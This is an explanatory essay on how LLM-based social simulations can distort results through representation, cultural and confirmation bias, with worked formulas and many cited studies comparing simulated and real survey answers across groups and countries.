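# Representation, Cultural and Confirmation Bias in Social Simulations Built on Language Models

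## How language-model social simulations work and what counts as distortion

A social simulation is a computer model of a group of people. Researchers give each simulated person some traits and a way of behaving, let them interact, and observe whether, for example, a rumour spreads, friendships form or a protest gathers support. Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the people. Critics often name three biases that may spoil the results. A model may portray some groups inaccurately because it learned from little text about them (representation bias). It may treat one culture's norms as universal (cultural bias). The simulated people may also seek and weigh evidence in a way that favours what they already believe (confirmation bias). Whether all three count as distortions depends on how the simulations work and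 what they have to match.

### From written rules to language models

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. Their usual tool is the agent-based model. *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* describes this method as simulating individual agents that follow pre-determined rules in order to study the large-scale features of a system. A simple example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents from two groups occupy squares on a grid. An agent moves if the share of its neighbours from its own group falls below a set minimum. Even a low minimum, which represents a mild preference for one's own group, can produce a highly segregated grid.

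Models of opinion work in much the same spirit. An agent's opinion is a number, o, and an equation fixes how the number moves when the agent hears from somebody else. In one simple version, a listener j who hears a speaker i shifts part of the way towards the speaker:

o_j (new) = o_j + μ(o_i − o_j), with μ between 0 and 1

A modeller who wants agents to resist unwelcome opinions can make μ shrink as the gap between the two opinions grows. Whether or not this is accurate psychology, the assumption is explicit, so a critic can change it and rerun the model.

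A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes as a mix of web data, encyclopaedic content and computer code. This stage is called pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. In the next stage, post-training, developers usually train the model on instructions and on human or automated ratings until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Post-training may also introduce new biases.

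To make the model play a person, a researcher writes a persona, a short description of traits such as age, job and politics, and includes it in every request. According to Taillandier and colleagues, most simulations leave the model itself unchanged, so their agents differ only in the text the model receives.

Language-model agents are appealing because they can argue in ordinary sentences, and researchers don't have to turn a worldview into a number beforehand. They also cost less than human participants. In *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, Wang, Tang and He (2025) estimate that 1,000 participants in Singapore would cost between 10,000 and 30,000 Singapore dollars for one hour. The best-known early simulation, Generative Agents (2023), put 25 characters in a virtual town, while AgentSociety (2025) runs more than 10,000.

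When a language model determines how agents behave, nobody can read the rule behind their behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers check these simulations against reality and found the checking inadequate. They argue that language models may worsen an old problem called equifinality, in which quite different individual rules produce the same aggregate pattern. With written rules, a modeller can list the candidates and reject those that fail to reproduce other known patterns. With a language model, as Taillandier and colleagues point out, the candidates lie inside weights that nobody can inspect, so a faulty account of how individuals behave can go unnoticed when the aggregate result is plausible. Modellers therefore have to decide how much behaviour to hand to the model and how much to keep as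 written rules, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls a "central design question".

### One step of a simulation

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, built a simulation small enough to follow by hand and published the prompts. Ten agents discuss a claim, for instance that the Earth is flat, by exchanging tweets over 100 steps. All ten run on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, which is now several generations old, though the simulation's mechanics are less dated.

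Suppose the program draws Olivia Garcia as the speaker and Maya Jackson as the listener. Garcia's persona is a 34-year-old Hispanic manager at a non-profit and a strong Democrat who starts with a strongly positive opinion of the claim. Jackson's is a 29-year-old Black marketing specialist and a strong Republican who starts with a strongly negative one. The program sends the model Garcia's persona and memory and asks for a tweet that reflects her honest belief. In a separate request, it then sends Jackson's persona and memory along with the new tweet, and asks what Jackson now believes and why.

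A second language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, converts the prose reply into a number from −2 (strongly negative about the claim) to +2 (strongly positive). Chuang and colleagues preferred this to asking the agents for their own ratings, which looked less reliable. On 100 replies, the classifier matched the majority verdict of three human raters 84% of the time. Finally, the program updates both agents' memories. In one design it appends the exchange to a growing record, and in another it asks the model to summarise the agent's experience so far and keeps only the summary. The next request involving Jackson includes the updated memory.

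In symbols, if m is a memory, x the tweet and r the reply, then a step for the listener is

r_j = model(persona_j, m_j, x_i)
o_j = classifier(r_j)
m_j (new) = update(m_j, x_i, r_j)

Nothing here corresponds to μ. Whether Jackson's opinion changes depends on which reply the model produces. If she is stubborn, the cause could be her persona, the tweets she saw, something in the training text or a habit from post-training, and the final number isn't enough to tell which.

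### Four parts of a simulation

It helps to divide a simulation of this kind into four parts, since each can go wrong while the others are in order.

| Part | Question it settles | Choice made by Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who is in the simulated society? | Ten personas, two at each of five starting opinions |
| Answers | What does each agent say or do, given its persona and situation? | One language model answers for everybody |
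| Updating | How does an agent's opinion change after a message? | The same model, working from persona, memory and the new tweet |
| Ties | Who hears from whom? | Random pairs, with no lasting friendships |

The designer chooses the simulated population. Eight of the ten personas hold a university degree, the other two are undergraduates, and only one is older than 41. Even if a model played these ten people perfectly, we would learn little about a country, because they don't represent most of its population. The designer often chooses the ties between agents as well. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that pairing agents at random leaves out homophily, the tendency of people to talk mostly to others like themselves. In other simulations the agents choose their own contacts, so the model's tendencies also shape the ties.

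Answers and updating are harder to separate, because one call to the model produces both. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper that Wang, Tang and He wrote with several others, treats them as one function. It defines a simulation as an environment, a set of agents and a set of rules, where each agent is a function from a message and a state to an action. This definition is enough for many purposes but too coarse for questions about bias. An agent could state a farmer's views on subsidies quite accurately and then abandon them after one tweet, which few farmers would do.

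Researchers can separate the effect of persuasion from other causes of opinion change by running a no-interaction baseline, in which the agents answer the same questions but never hear from one another. Chuang and colleagues ran one in which each agent reported its opinion ten times. Opinions still tended to move towards the accepted facts, so researchers cannot attribute all the movement in the full simulation to persuasion.

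### Distortion as error against a target

An error has to be an error about something. In a social simulation that something is the target population, the real people whose behaviour the researcher wants to reproduce. A distortion is a systematic gap between a simulated quantity and the same quantity in the target population. For a quantity q,

distortion in q = (average of q over many runs) − (q in the target population)

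Averaging is needed because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one odd run is not enough to show distortion. *Validating language models as study participants*, an essay on a Columbia University statistics blog, similarly requires that using model output in place of human data not systematically bias the estimate of the human quantity, such as an average effect or a regression coefficient.

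The quantity can be something other than an average, such as the standard deviation. Suppose half a town strongly favours a new road (+2) and half strongly opposes it (−2). A simulation in which every resident is neutral gets the mean right, at 0, but gives a standard deviation of 0 instead of 2. It would mislead anyone using it to predict the next council meeting. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most checked the mean and fewer checked the variance.

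Distortion is also different from poor performance. Wang, Tang and He discuss CryptoTrade, a language-model agent that stands in for human traders in a cryptocurrency market. The GPT-4 version returned 25.72% in a rising market, where buying and holding returned 22.59%, and lost 13.72% in a falling market, where buying and holding lost 12.24%. These figures measure how well the agent trades, but showing whether it trades like a person would require a comparison with what human traders did. Wang, Tang and He partly acknowledge this when they ask how to evaluate a simulated market of traders with different styles.

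A bias that real people have therefore belongs in the simulation. People tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and Wang, Wu and colleagues report that language models show this loss aversion more weakly than humans do. This makes a model a worse stand-in for a household deciding whether to sell a house at a loss, even though an economist might call the model more sensible. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts that reproducing human biases accurately may be desirable, but argues that language models tend to have different biases because their training data do not represent human diversity.

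Confirmation bias is the most important case here. When Chuang and colleagues started all ten agents as firm believers that global warming is a hoax, the group ended at an average of −1.3, well on the side of rejecting the hoax theory. The agents' grasp of climate science improved, but they seem to be a poor simulation of committed climate sceptics, although the study had no human comparison group, so the size of the gap is unknown. A simulation is distorted if its agents show either less or more confirmation bias than the target population does on that topic.

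One objection to judging simulations for distortion is that human behaviour has no single ground truth, since people act differently in circumstances that nobody can repeat. Wang, Wu and colleagues answer that a simulation should be faithful to observed patterns of behaviour rather than to a perfect record. I would expect anyone running a survey to meet at least that standard, and the reply seems right wherever observations exist.

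*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* relays the other, more awkward objection, which is that even a model that almost always matched people would leave some doubt, that only human data could settle it, and that researchers might then as well use the human data. The argument is strong against silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a model generates by playing many personas, because researchers could pay to survey real people instead. It is weaker when the question is how a whole network would react to a rule that nobody has tried, because no human data on the outcome exist. But that also leaves nothing to compare the simulated outcome with. The designer has to check each part separately against whatever human evidence exists for it, and hope that the parts remain accurate when combined.

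### The three names

In a February 2025 section on bias in training data, Wang, Tang and He list "representation bias, cultural bias, and confirmation bias" and write that each can distort the outcome of a simulation. The details they then give do not match this list.

The text describes cultural bias, occupational and socioeconomic bias, and gender bias. Training text comes mostly from English-speaking countries, so models have a limited grasp of other societies' norms. Workers in manufacturing and agriculture leave few digital traces, so their experience is largely absent from the training data. Models are three to six times more likely to pick an occupation that fits the stereotype of a person's gender. The text doesn't list representation bias separately, though the passage on manufacturing and agricultural workers is a fair example of it. It neither defines confirmation bias nor gives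 an example.

The same sentence naming the three biases appears in *Can LLM Simulations Truly Reflect Humanity?*, the version written for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both the first version of the companion paper, *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (2025), and the current one discuss cultural, gender, occupational and socioeconomic bias, but not confirmation bias.

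There is reason to think that the short position paper's failure to describe confirmation bias is more than an accident of editing. The biases it does describe all concern training data, where the text about certain people or customs is thin or skewed. Confirmation bias instead concerns how someone treats evidence after receiving it. Chuang and colleagues define it as a tendency to read information as confirming one's views and to discount what contradicts them, and they deliberately introduce it into their agents with an instruction in the prompt.

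The thesis to test is that the three biases are different kinds of thing. Representation bias concerns which people the model portrays well, cultural bias which norms it assumes, and confirmation bias how beliefs change. Of the four parts, representation bias should appear first in the answers, as accuracy that varies from group to group. Confirmation bias arises in updating. Cultural bias can arise in several parts, since norms govern what people say, whom they defer to and whom they befriend.

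If the thesis is right, measuring one bias is no substitute for measuring another. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that existing cross-cultural studies identify whose perspectives models favour but rarely measure how evenly accuracy is spread across populations. For example, a model might be far more accurate about Germans than about Kenyans, while its mistakes about Kenyans lean in no particular direction. The portrayal would then be uneven even though no culture served as the default.

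The three biases do not cover every problem with social simulations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) lists diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalization as the challenges for the field. The thesis here is narrower. It would be hard to defend if every apparent case of cultural bias were explained by thin coverage of some group, or if agents that seemed to cling to their beliefs were only repeating the opinion the model gives without a persona.

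## Representation bias: which people the model portrays poorly

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) classifies the ways a machine-learning system can go wrong by the stage at which the problem starts. It defines representation bias as what occurs when the data used to develop a system under-represent part of the population and the system works poorly for some of the people it is used on as a result. The definition excludes under-representation that does no harm and poor performance that has another cause.

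Data about a group can be scarce for several reasons. A developer may collect data in Boston and use the system in Indianapolis, or keep using Boston data that are 30 years old. Collection may be uneven, as when the only records of an infectious disease come from patients ill enough to need screening. The group may also be small. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a perfect sample of those adults contains little data about pregnancy.

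In an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag put this last point mathematically. Training looks for the function with the lowest average error on the training data. If a minority makes up a share s of those data, then

average error = (1 − s) × (error on the majority) + s × (error on the minority)

With s = 0.05, an improvement for the majority counts 19 times as much as an equal improvement for the minority, so a model that cannot fit both groups well will tend to fit the majority.

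A useful test for representation bias is to add data on the group a model handles poorly and see whether the model improves. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves, which points to representation bias. Her colleague has a hiring model that underrates women. Adding more women to its data changes nothing, because the fault is in the human ratings it learns from rather than in how few women the data includes.

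### Wrong averages and lost variety

A model can portray a group poorly in a simulation by getting the group's average wrong. It can also flatten the group, which means it gets the average right but loses the real differences between members.

Suppose half of a country's people live in rural areas, where 30% support a policy, and half live in cities, where 70% do. True support is 50%. If city people wrote 90% of the text about the policy, a model that reproduces the balance of opinion in that text will put support too high, at 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 66%.

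A quota that makes half the personas rural and half urban fixes the population's make-up but not the answers, because the training data contains very little writing by rural people. The policy is supported by 50% of the model's rural personas and 70% of its urban ones, so simulated support is now 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%.

The same split works for any number of groups. Let group g make up a share w of the target population and s of the simulated one. Let t be the support among its real members and a the support among its personas. Then

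simulated support − true support = Σ (s − w) × a + Σ w × (a − t)

where each sum runs over the groups. Quotas bring the first sum to zero. The second is what the personas get wrong, 10 points in this example, and no quota touches it.

| Simulation | Rural share | Rural support | Urban support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Text taken as it comes | 10% | 30% | 70% | 66% |
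| Correct quotas, poor rural personas | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Correct quotas, both groups answer alike | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct quotas, everyone gives their group's majority answer | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a simulation portrays each group accurately. When both simulated groups answer alike, or everyone follows the local majority, the total is exactly right even though the simulation is wrong about both groups.

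Language models come close to ignoring differences between demographic groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts the average across the survey's groups for every group. The baseline was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 comparisons. A simulator can also score well overall while simulating one group badly. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator's agreement with human data was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, although the subsamples are small, so the gap is only suggestive.

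Flattening is harder to detect with a single yes-or-no question, because the average answer also determines the spread. Detecting it takes several questions or a longer scale, like the one for the town divided over a new road. Personas that avoid the ends of such a scale can match a group's average and still leave out the people with the most extreme views, who may be the most willing to start a protest.

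### Whose answers go wrong

An early large measurement came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score numbers the possible answers in order and measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match another:

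score = 1 − (average shift) / (number of answers − 1)

A question might have four answers, from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If everyone in a group says "A great deal" and the model always picks the next answer along, the shift is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the model always picks "Not at all", the score is 0.

People aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers scored low with every model. These scores measure the model prior, the opinion a model gives when it has no persona and no assigned opinion. Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether a persona closes the gap, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the opinions of whichever group they had to play, but by about the same amount for each group, so the groups they had represented poorly without a persona were still represented worse than the others.

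The models in that study are long obsolete, but later work has also found uneven accuracy. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which silicon samples were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

The amount of text about a group may matter less than who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) that online text rarely records its author's identity. When a passage mentions that somebody is blind, the author may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person may then produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say, an error they call misportrayal. For example, when asked for a visually impaired person's view of immigration, GPT-4 mentioned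 being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. One question asked what it is like to be such a person in America. For this question, they compared four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 16 of the 24 for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people. On political questions, which allowed 48 comparisons per identity, the counts for the same three groups were 32, 27 and 15. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, the effect disappeared.

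A simple scarcity of data does not easily explain the result for White personas, since White Americans are well represented on the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so text containing the word "White" often comes from others. If so, the scarce material is text in which people write as members of the group, and the amount a group writes would be a poor guide to how well a model portrays it.

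If this explanation is right, a name should work better in a prompt than a label, because authors' names often appear beside their text. Names usually did work better for Black personas. A name such as Darnell Pierre moved most models' answers towards those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names did less for White personas, which is a little surprising if White people's silence about race causes the problem.

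### Too little variety within groups

The same experiment found flattening on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity, with the models' answers varying less than people's. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the answer scale. Non-binary personas repeatedly mentioned having their pronouns ignored, while human participants also described using several sets of pronouns or being told that they didn't look non-binary enough. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

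Santurkar and colleagues had seen an extreme case in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any group of real Democrats would be likely to give him.

It is doubtful that all of this belongs under representation bias. Flattening affects well-documented groups as well as obscure ones, so scarcity cannot be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the likeliest text and discourages a wide range of answers. That seems too quick. Suppose 30% of the relevant passages say "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability p. The standard training loss is then

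loss = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln (1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 0.3. The objective rewards a model for keeping the variety in its text, at least where the model can recognise it.

Post-training is a likelier cause. All four models in the experiment had undergone some form of it, and Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested base models in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* because post-training tends to narrow the range of answers. Another possible cause is that the model merges subgroups it should keep separate, such as Black women and White women. Suresh and Guttag use a separate term, aggregation bias, for inappropriately combining distinct populations. Flattening counts as representation bias only to the extent that it is worse for groups that appear little in the model's training data.

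A silicon sample can also lose the combinations of answers that real people give, even when its total for each question is right. Suppose half the respondents in a survey favour both higher taxes and stricter gun laws, and the other half oppose both. A silicon sample could report the same 50% support on each question even if every simulated person favoured one policy and opposed the other, which no real respondent did.

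Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a measure to catch this. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and find the distance from each human to the nearest simulated person. Then they take the 95th percentile of those distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, and divide it by the same figure for the distance to the nearest other human:

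coverage gap = (95th-percentile distance, human to nearest simulated person) / (95th-percentile distance, human to nearest other human)

A fresh sample of humans scores 1.00. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the US part of the World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. All six did worse than a crude statistical generator, which scored 1.16 and 1.25 by drawing each answer separately from the human percentages, ignoring how one person's answers relate to each other.

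The crude generator has an unfair advantage because it starts from the real percentages. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match those percentages, the scores fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second. The models then scored better than the crude generator but still fell well short of a human sample. Stronger models such as gpt-5.4 narrowed but did not close the gap on the election survey. Simulating more people lowered the scores only slowly, and even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans, the three models tested at that size stayed above 1.

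Some of the models bunched their simulated people around typical profiles, and others, on the election survey, produced people unlike anyone in the human sample. Kumagae and Kaneko liken the first problem to flattening and the second to misportrayal. Their study covers only the United States and doesn't report which groups the models portray worst, so it provides strong evidence of lost variety but little evidence about scarcity.

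### Too much difference between groups

A model can understate the differences within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that studies usually check only whether members of a group look too similar, and that they should also compare how much variation demographic traits explain in the human data and in the model's output.

Musical taste is a good test of how models portray social groups, because real tastes follow social lines only loosely. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a persona for each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US arts survey, using seven traits, including age, race, income and education. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answer as each persona a total of 60 times, giving 554,940 simulated respondents. Each said which of 17 music genres they liked.

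The simulated people liked far too many music genres. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked between 40% and 46%, depending on which company's model was used. About 26% of real respondents liked gospel, compared with 89% of those simulated with DeepSeek.

The models got the links between race and taste wrong in several ways. Ma and colleagues estimated how much being White changes the chance of liking a genre, holding other traits constant. Each simulated figure below is the human figure plus their estimate of the models' bias.

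| Genre | Effect of being White, real respondents | Effect of being White, simulated respondents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reggae | −4 points | −40 points | Inflated |
| Electronic | No clear effect | −14 points | Invented |
| Pop | +8 points | −17 points | Reversed |
| Gospel | −13 points | −6 points | Weakened |

If scarce text caused these errors, the models should have done worst on people who are poorly represented online. Ma and colleagues compared each respondent's real and simulated lists of favourite genres, and only women fitted this pattern. Overall, the models did slightly worse on White respondents than on others, and worse on richer and better-educated people. The result for race depended on the genre's popularity, with the models less accurate for non-White respondents on popular genres and for White respondents on unpopular ones. The models greatly exaggerated White people's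 liking for folk and bluegrass, which probably explains part of the gap on unpopular genres.

Ma and colleagues offer a conjecture that would preserve a version of the scarcity account. The internet contains many statements about taste, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but few records of what a representative set of people listen to. A model could therefore be trained on a lot of text about a group that contains little information about its behaviour. Their design cannot test this, though their results do suggest that stereotypes can do as much damage as missing data.

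### Whether larger models help

If scarcity is the problem, training bigger models on more text might fix it. Ziems and colleagues tested this with 85 models that share the design of Alibaba's openly released Qwen3 model. The models learned from the same web text but differed in size and training computation. Each predicted how people in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, and more training computation reduced the error in all 17.

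A separate comparison of 35 larger base models provides the evidence that underrepresented people benefit less. Ziems and colleagues measured how well a model's general ability, as scored on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, predicts its accuracy about each population. General ability accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy about Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The researchers then counted mentions of each region's largest cities in a sample of the web text. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Myanmar's 761 times. Across regions, the logarithm of these counts had a correlation of 0.7 with how strongly general ability predicted accuracy.

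This is more direct evidence for scarcity than most studies provide, because it comes from counting the text. It is only a correlation, though, and Pakistan doesn't fit it very well, with nearly five times as many mentions as Myanmar and no stronger a link. A weak link to general ability also doesn't imply slow improvement. In the controlled experiment, the error for Myanmar fell by about 0.25 for every tenfold increase in computation. The best of the larger models had an error of 0.48, so Ziems and colleagues estimate that 10^(0.48/0.25), or about 83 times as much computation, would bring it close to zero. They warn that such extrapolations are rough, but the estimate makes it hard to argue that the error for Myanmar will stay high however much computation is used.

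These results all come from base models choosing between fixed answers, so they may not hold for post-trained assistants or for agents that argue in full sentences.

### A hard case: simulated voters in three countries

*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) uses the term more loosely, to mean "significantly better performance for certain groups relative to others". This definition does not depend on the cause, so it covers any significant gap between groups, whether it comes from scarce text, foreign assumptions or a question that is harder to answer.

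In one study, GPT-3.5-Turbo played respondents to surveys in the United States, Germany and China, and its answers were compared with those of the real people. It matched the votes of 95.8% of Democrats and 89.9% of Republicans in the 2020 US election. In Germany it matched more than 80% of voters for three of the main parties but did much worse on voters for the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left. It predicted political opinions better for Americans than for Chinese respondents, for whom its accuracy was close to random guessing.

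The gap between the United States and Germany may have little to do with training text. The personas stated each American's party, so a simple rule that people vote for their own party's candidate would predict most of their votes without a language model. German voters have more parties to choose from and may vote with a coalition in mind, so their party and ideology reveal less about their vote. Qi and colleagues suggest strategic voting as an explanation. A fairer comparison would measure how much the model improves on a simple rule in each country.

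The scarcity account also fits poorly with the results by age. The model was least accurate for voters aged 18 to 30, who are very unlikely to be the age group that writes least online, and its accuracy rose with voters' age. Santurkar and colleagues, however, found that people over 65 were among the worst matched. The first study predicted votes from personas that included party, while Santurkar and colleagues compared opinions without a persona, so an age group can evidently be easy to simulate for one purpose and hard for another.

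The Chinese result is the hardest to classify. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the dominance of English in the training text and to the Western background of the model's developers. English-heavy text could contain too little about Chinese people for the model to portray them accurately, which would be representation bias. It could also make the model's answers resemble an American's, which would be cultural bias. The questions also differed, with Americans answering about topics such as abortion and gun control, and Chinese respondents about topics such as nationalism and free markets.

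A score that records only matches and mismatches cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't record the direction of the errors. Errors that consistently leaned towards American opinions would suggest a cultural default, while errors that shrank after training on more Chinese text would suggest that the model had seen too little of it. Both could be true, since a model trained on little text about a population would likely fill the gap from the text that makes up most of its training data.

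## Cultural bias: whose norms the model treats as the default

A model shows cultural bias when it applies one culture's norms by default to people who don't share them. If its answers match a population's poorly, as GPT-3.5's do with those of Chinese survey respondents, the cause may instead be that it learned too little about the culture. It therefore helps to distinguish what a model has learned about a culture from what it applies.

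### Knowing a norm and applying it

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, as an American might. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The model had the right fact but didn't use it until the question named the country.

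A model can therefore lack knowledge of a culture, apply the wrong norms to it, or do both.

| | Model applies the culture's own norms | Model applies foreign norms |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented culture | Asked the colour of pumpkins in Japan, GPT-4o answers green | Asked in Japanese, with no country named, GPT-4o answers orange |
| Thinly documented culture | Asked what fabrics South Indians wear to celebrate, a model answers silk and leaves out cotton | Playing Iraqis, a model has about 40% of them trust their family completely, nearer to the real American figure (60%) than to the Iraqi one (over 95%) |

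The orange pumpkin is the most informative case because GPT-4o already had the answer, so more text about Japan might change nothing. The South Indian reply is an invented example of a real pattern. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about customs in named regions of India. Between 61% and 75% of the answers were partly right, and at most 21% were fully right. The Iraqi figures come from *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, which tested GLM-4-9B, an open Chinese model. Neither study counted the training text about these places, so putting the two cases in the lower row is a judgement.

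That judgement can be hard, as the results for Jordan show. When asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of real Jordanians choose security, while 70% of Americans choose freedom. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B played Jordanians in English and gave freedom a probability of 100%. When the researchers asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79%, so it had apparently learned what Jordanians tend to say, even though its English answer suggested otherwise. A stricter test would also have the model play Americans in Arabic, to check whether the language alone shifts its answers towards security.

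Veselovsky and colleagues measured the difference between knowing and using as

gap = (accuracy in English with the country named) − (accuracy in the local language with no country named)

They tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with questions such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed much of the gap, so it evidently came more from a missing cue about the place than from poor command of the language.

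This matters for simulations because a persona often lists age, job and politics without a country. But when the prompt named the country, the models' short stories also became slightly more alike and more stereotyped.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested whose customs models follow by default, using 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a birthday guest hands the host a wrapped present, which hosts in Indonesia customarily open later. When no country was named, three open models gave advice that matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the difference to between 7 and 9 points. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from the default. The rest could come from models not knowing the other countries' customs, or from the default persisting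 even when the country was named.

Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal state before and after the prompt named a country. Naming the United States changed it least, even in Qwen-3.5, which Alibaba develops in China. This suggests that the models default to an American setting when the prompt names no country.

A wrong answer about a culture can also come from the prompt. When Arif and colleagues named a country and stated a false norm for it, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer in only 25.5% of the cases it got right from the country's name alone. When they stopped the model from reading the false norm while it wrote its answer, the share rose to 88.9%, so the model still had the knowledge. Simulated people read each other's messages, so one agent's false claim about local customs might cause the same kind of error in another, which an observer could wrongly blame on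 the model's cultural default.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Most studies measure cultural bias by giving a model a survey that people in many countries have already answered. The usual choice is the World Values Survey, which covers 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions to place countries on a cultural map, including how important God is, whether abortion is justifiable and whether greater respect for authority would be good.

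The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, with their emphasis on religion and authority, to secular ones. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combinations of answers that best separate countries, and turns each country's ten average answers into a position (x, y). Researchers convert a model's answers in the same way and calculate

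distance = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

Suppose a model is at (0.5, 0) and a country is at (−1, −2). The distance between them is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. A second country at (2, 2) is also 2.5 away, but in the opposite direction. The model is more secular and self-expressive than the first country, and more traditional and survival-minded than the second. Distance therefore doesn't show the direction of the error, and neither does a count of matches and mismatches.

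*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* includes a measure that keeps the direction. For each survey question, it compares simulated Iraqis with both real populations:

lean towards the US = (difference from real Iraqis) − (difference from real Americans)

A positive result means that the simulated Iraqis resemble real Americans more than real Iraqis. More than half of the questions gave a positive result. This suggests a bias toward American norms, but flattening could also produce some of these results. On trust in family, GLM-4-9B gave about 40% for both Iraqis and Americans, below the real figure for either. A model that avoids near-unanimous answers will be closer to the more divided population, which here was the Americans.

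### The Western tilt

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the map to compare OpenAI's models with 107 countries and territories. The final version, from 2024, covers five models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The prompts described the respondent as "an average human being" or used one of nine similar wordings. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, and their positions were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

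This alone is not a distortion, because the average person isn't Jordanian and a model with no persona has to answer somehow. Tao and colleagues ran the more relevant test by telling each model that the person was born and lived in a particular country.

| Country | Distance from GPT-4o, no country named | Distance from GPT-4o, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
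| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people in 71% of the countries. For Jordan the error almost disappeared, so the model could approximate Jordanians' answers fairly well even though its default answers didn't show it. GPT-4o matched Finns well by default but less well when told to answer as a Finn, which suggests that the first match owed little to knowledge of Finland. A small distance can simply mean that a country happens to resemble the model's default.

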